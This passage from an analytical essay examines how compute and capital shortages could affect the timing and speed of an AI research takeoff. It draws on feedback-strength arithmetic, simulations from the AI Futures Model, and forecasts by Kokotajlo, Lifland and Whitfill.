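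Feedback below the threshold makes a compute shortage worse. At 9% per point, the feedback's strength is about 0.6, so a 1% improvement in algorithms eventually leads to another 0.6%, which leads to another 0.36%, and so on, for a total of 2.5%. If a lab misses the first 1% because it couldn't run enough experiments, it loses all 2.5%. If the strength were 0.9, the total would be 10%, although it would take longer to build up. Improvements can keep accelerating without new chips only if the strength is above 1.

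Compute growth would therefore become more valuable as AI approached the threshold, but could become much less important once AI had crossed it. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) derives a similar threshold and finds that progress just above it can look much like ordinary acceleration, so we might not notice the change straight away. Fast progress doesn't prove that AI has crossed the threshold, because rapid compute growth can also make progress fast.

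Revenue that pays for more compute is another source of feedback. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) finds that growth becomes explosive when the combined feedback through technology and the economy is strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. In one simulation, this happens within six years if AI does all software research and 5% of research in other fields.

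A capital shortage weakens the economic feedback. Suppose the technological feedback had a strength of 0.7 and the economic feedback added 0.4. Progress would accelerate by itself, because the total of 1.1 is above 1. If a shortage halved the economic feedback, the total would fall to 0.9 and the acceleration would eventually fade. The shortage could then determine whether a takeoff sustained itself, as well as how long it lasted.

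The calibration is very rough, and Whitfill and Cunningham call it a first draft in their note for METR, the research organisation that measures time horizons. They see several possible bottlenecks but no overwhelming evidence for any of them, so they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### A squeeze before or during the takeoff

The AI Futures Model can show how the timing of a shortage matters. The table gives the model's results under Kokotajlo's settings if compute for training and experiments stops growing on a given date, which is much worse than a typical capital shortage.

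| When compute stops growing | AI does all of a lab's coding | Time from then to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 2030 | 1.3 years |
| Start of 2027 | 2039 | Well over 5 years |
| Start of 2029 | March 2031 | About 4 years |

If compute growth stops in 2027, the takeoff starts about nine years later than it otherwise would. If growth stops in 2029, the delay is only about one year, because by then the lab has most of the compute it needs to automate coding. But the takeoff itself still takes three times as long as it would have if growth had continued.

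The second effect depends on the model's assumption that experiments remain a tight limit. In 38% of the simulations in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, improvements in research taste alone would make each doubling of AI's contribution to research faster than the last. In the median simulation, each doubling would take 20% longer than the one before if only taste improved. More compute then helps keep the takeoff going, and in some simulations AI can't reach superintelligence without it.

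A takeoff of less than a year would run mostly on compute that labs had already paid for. Lifland gives a 30% chance that AI goes from automated coding to superintelligence in less than a year, and a 60% chance that it does so in less than three years. That leaves a 40% chance that the takeoff would last at least three years, which is long enough for a shortage of capital to slow it.

The squeeze since October 2026 would mostly affect compute due in 2028 or later, so its effect on a takeoff depends on when the takeoff starts. The AI Futures Project reported in early 2026 that Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. If he is right, compute growth would slow around the start of the takeoff, which would mainly affect the takeoff's speed. If automated coding is still five or more years away, a lasting squeeze could also delay the start.

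### Could a delayed takeoff be faster?

Kokotajlo suspects that if AI takes a long time to automate research, the takeoff afterwards could be extremely fast because so much compute will have accumulated. The first AI systems able to do the research might also use compute very inefficiently, which would leave a lot of room for quick improvement. In his model, however, earlier takeoffs tend to be faster, though he isn't sure the model is correct.

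This is a stronger argument against pausing research than against a shortage of capital. If labs stopped research for three years while companies kept building data centres, the takeoff would begin with far more compute than without the pause. But a capital shortage also reduces how many chips accumulate.

In the model of Whitfill and colleagues, a lab with slower compute growth reaches each level of capability later, but with the same amount of compute. Suppose a takeoff begins when a lab has 27 times its present compute. The lab gets there in three years if its compute triples every year, or in six if growth halves and tripling takes two years. The takeoff would start with the same stock of chips in both cases, but compute would grow more slowly afterwards in the second.

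*An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* also suggests that a takeoff delayed by low investment would tend to be slower. In its simple model, a takeoff that comes early because companies invested more is likely to be faster.

A capital shortage could still make a takeoff faster if it ended just before the takeoff began. Suppose compute growth halved for two years, and investors then rushed back when they saw AI doing research. To return to the old trend in one year, a lab would have to multiply its compute by nine instead of the usual three. Fabs and power suppliers probably couldn't supply that much in a year, especially if they had also cut back during the shortage.

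A lab could increase its R&D compute much faster by taking chips away from customers than by buying more. Investors who wanted profits might push a lab to cut research from two-thirds of its compute to one-third. The lab would then progress more slowly towards automated research, but it would still own the chips. When its AI systems became good enough to do the research, it could switch the chips back and double its R&D compute within days.
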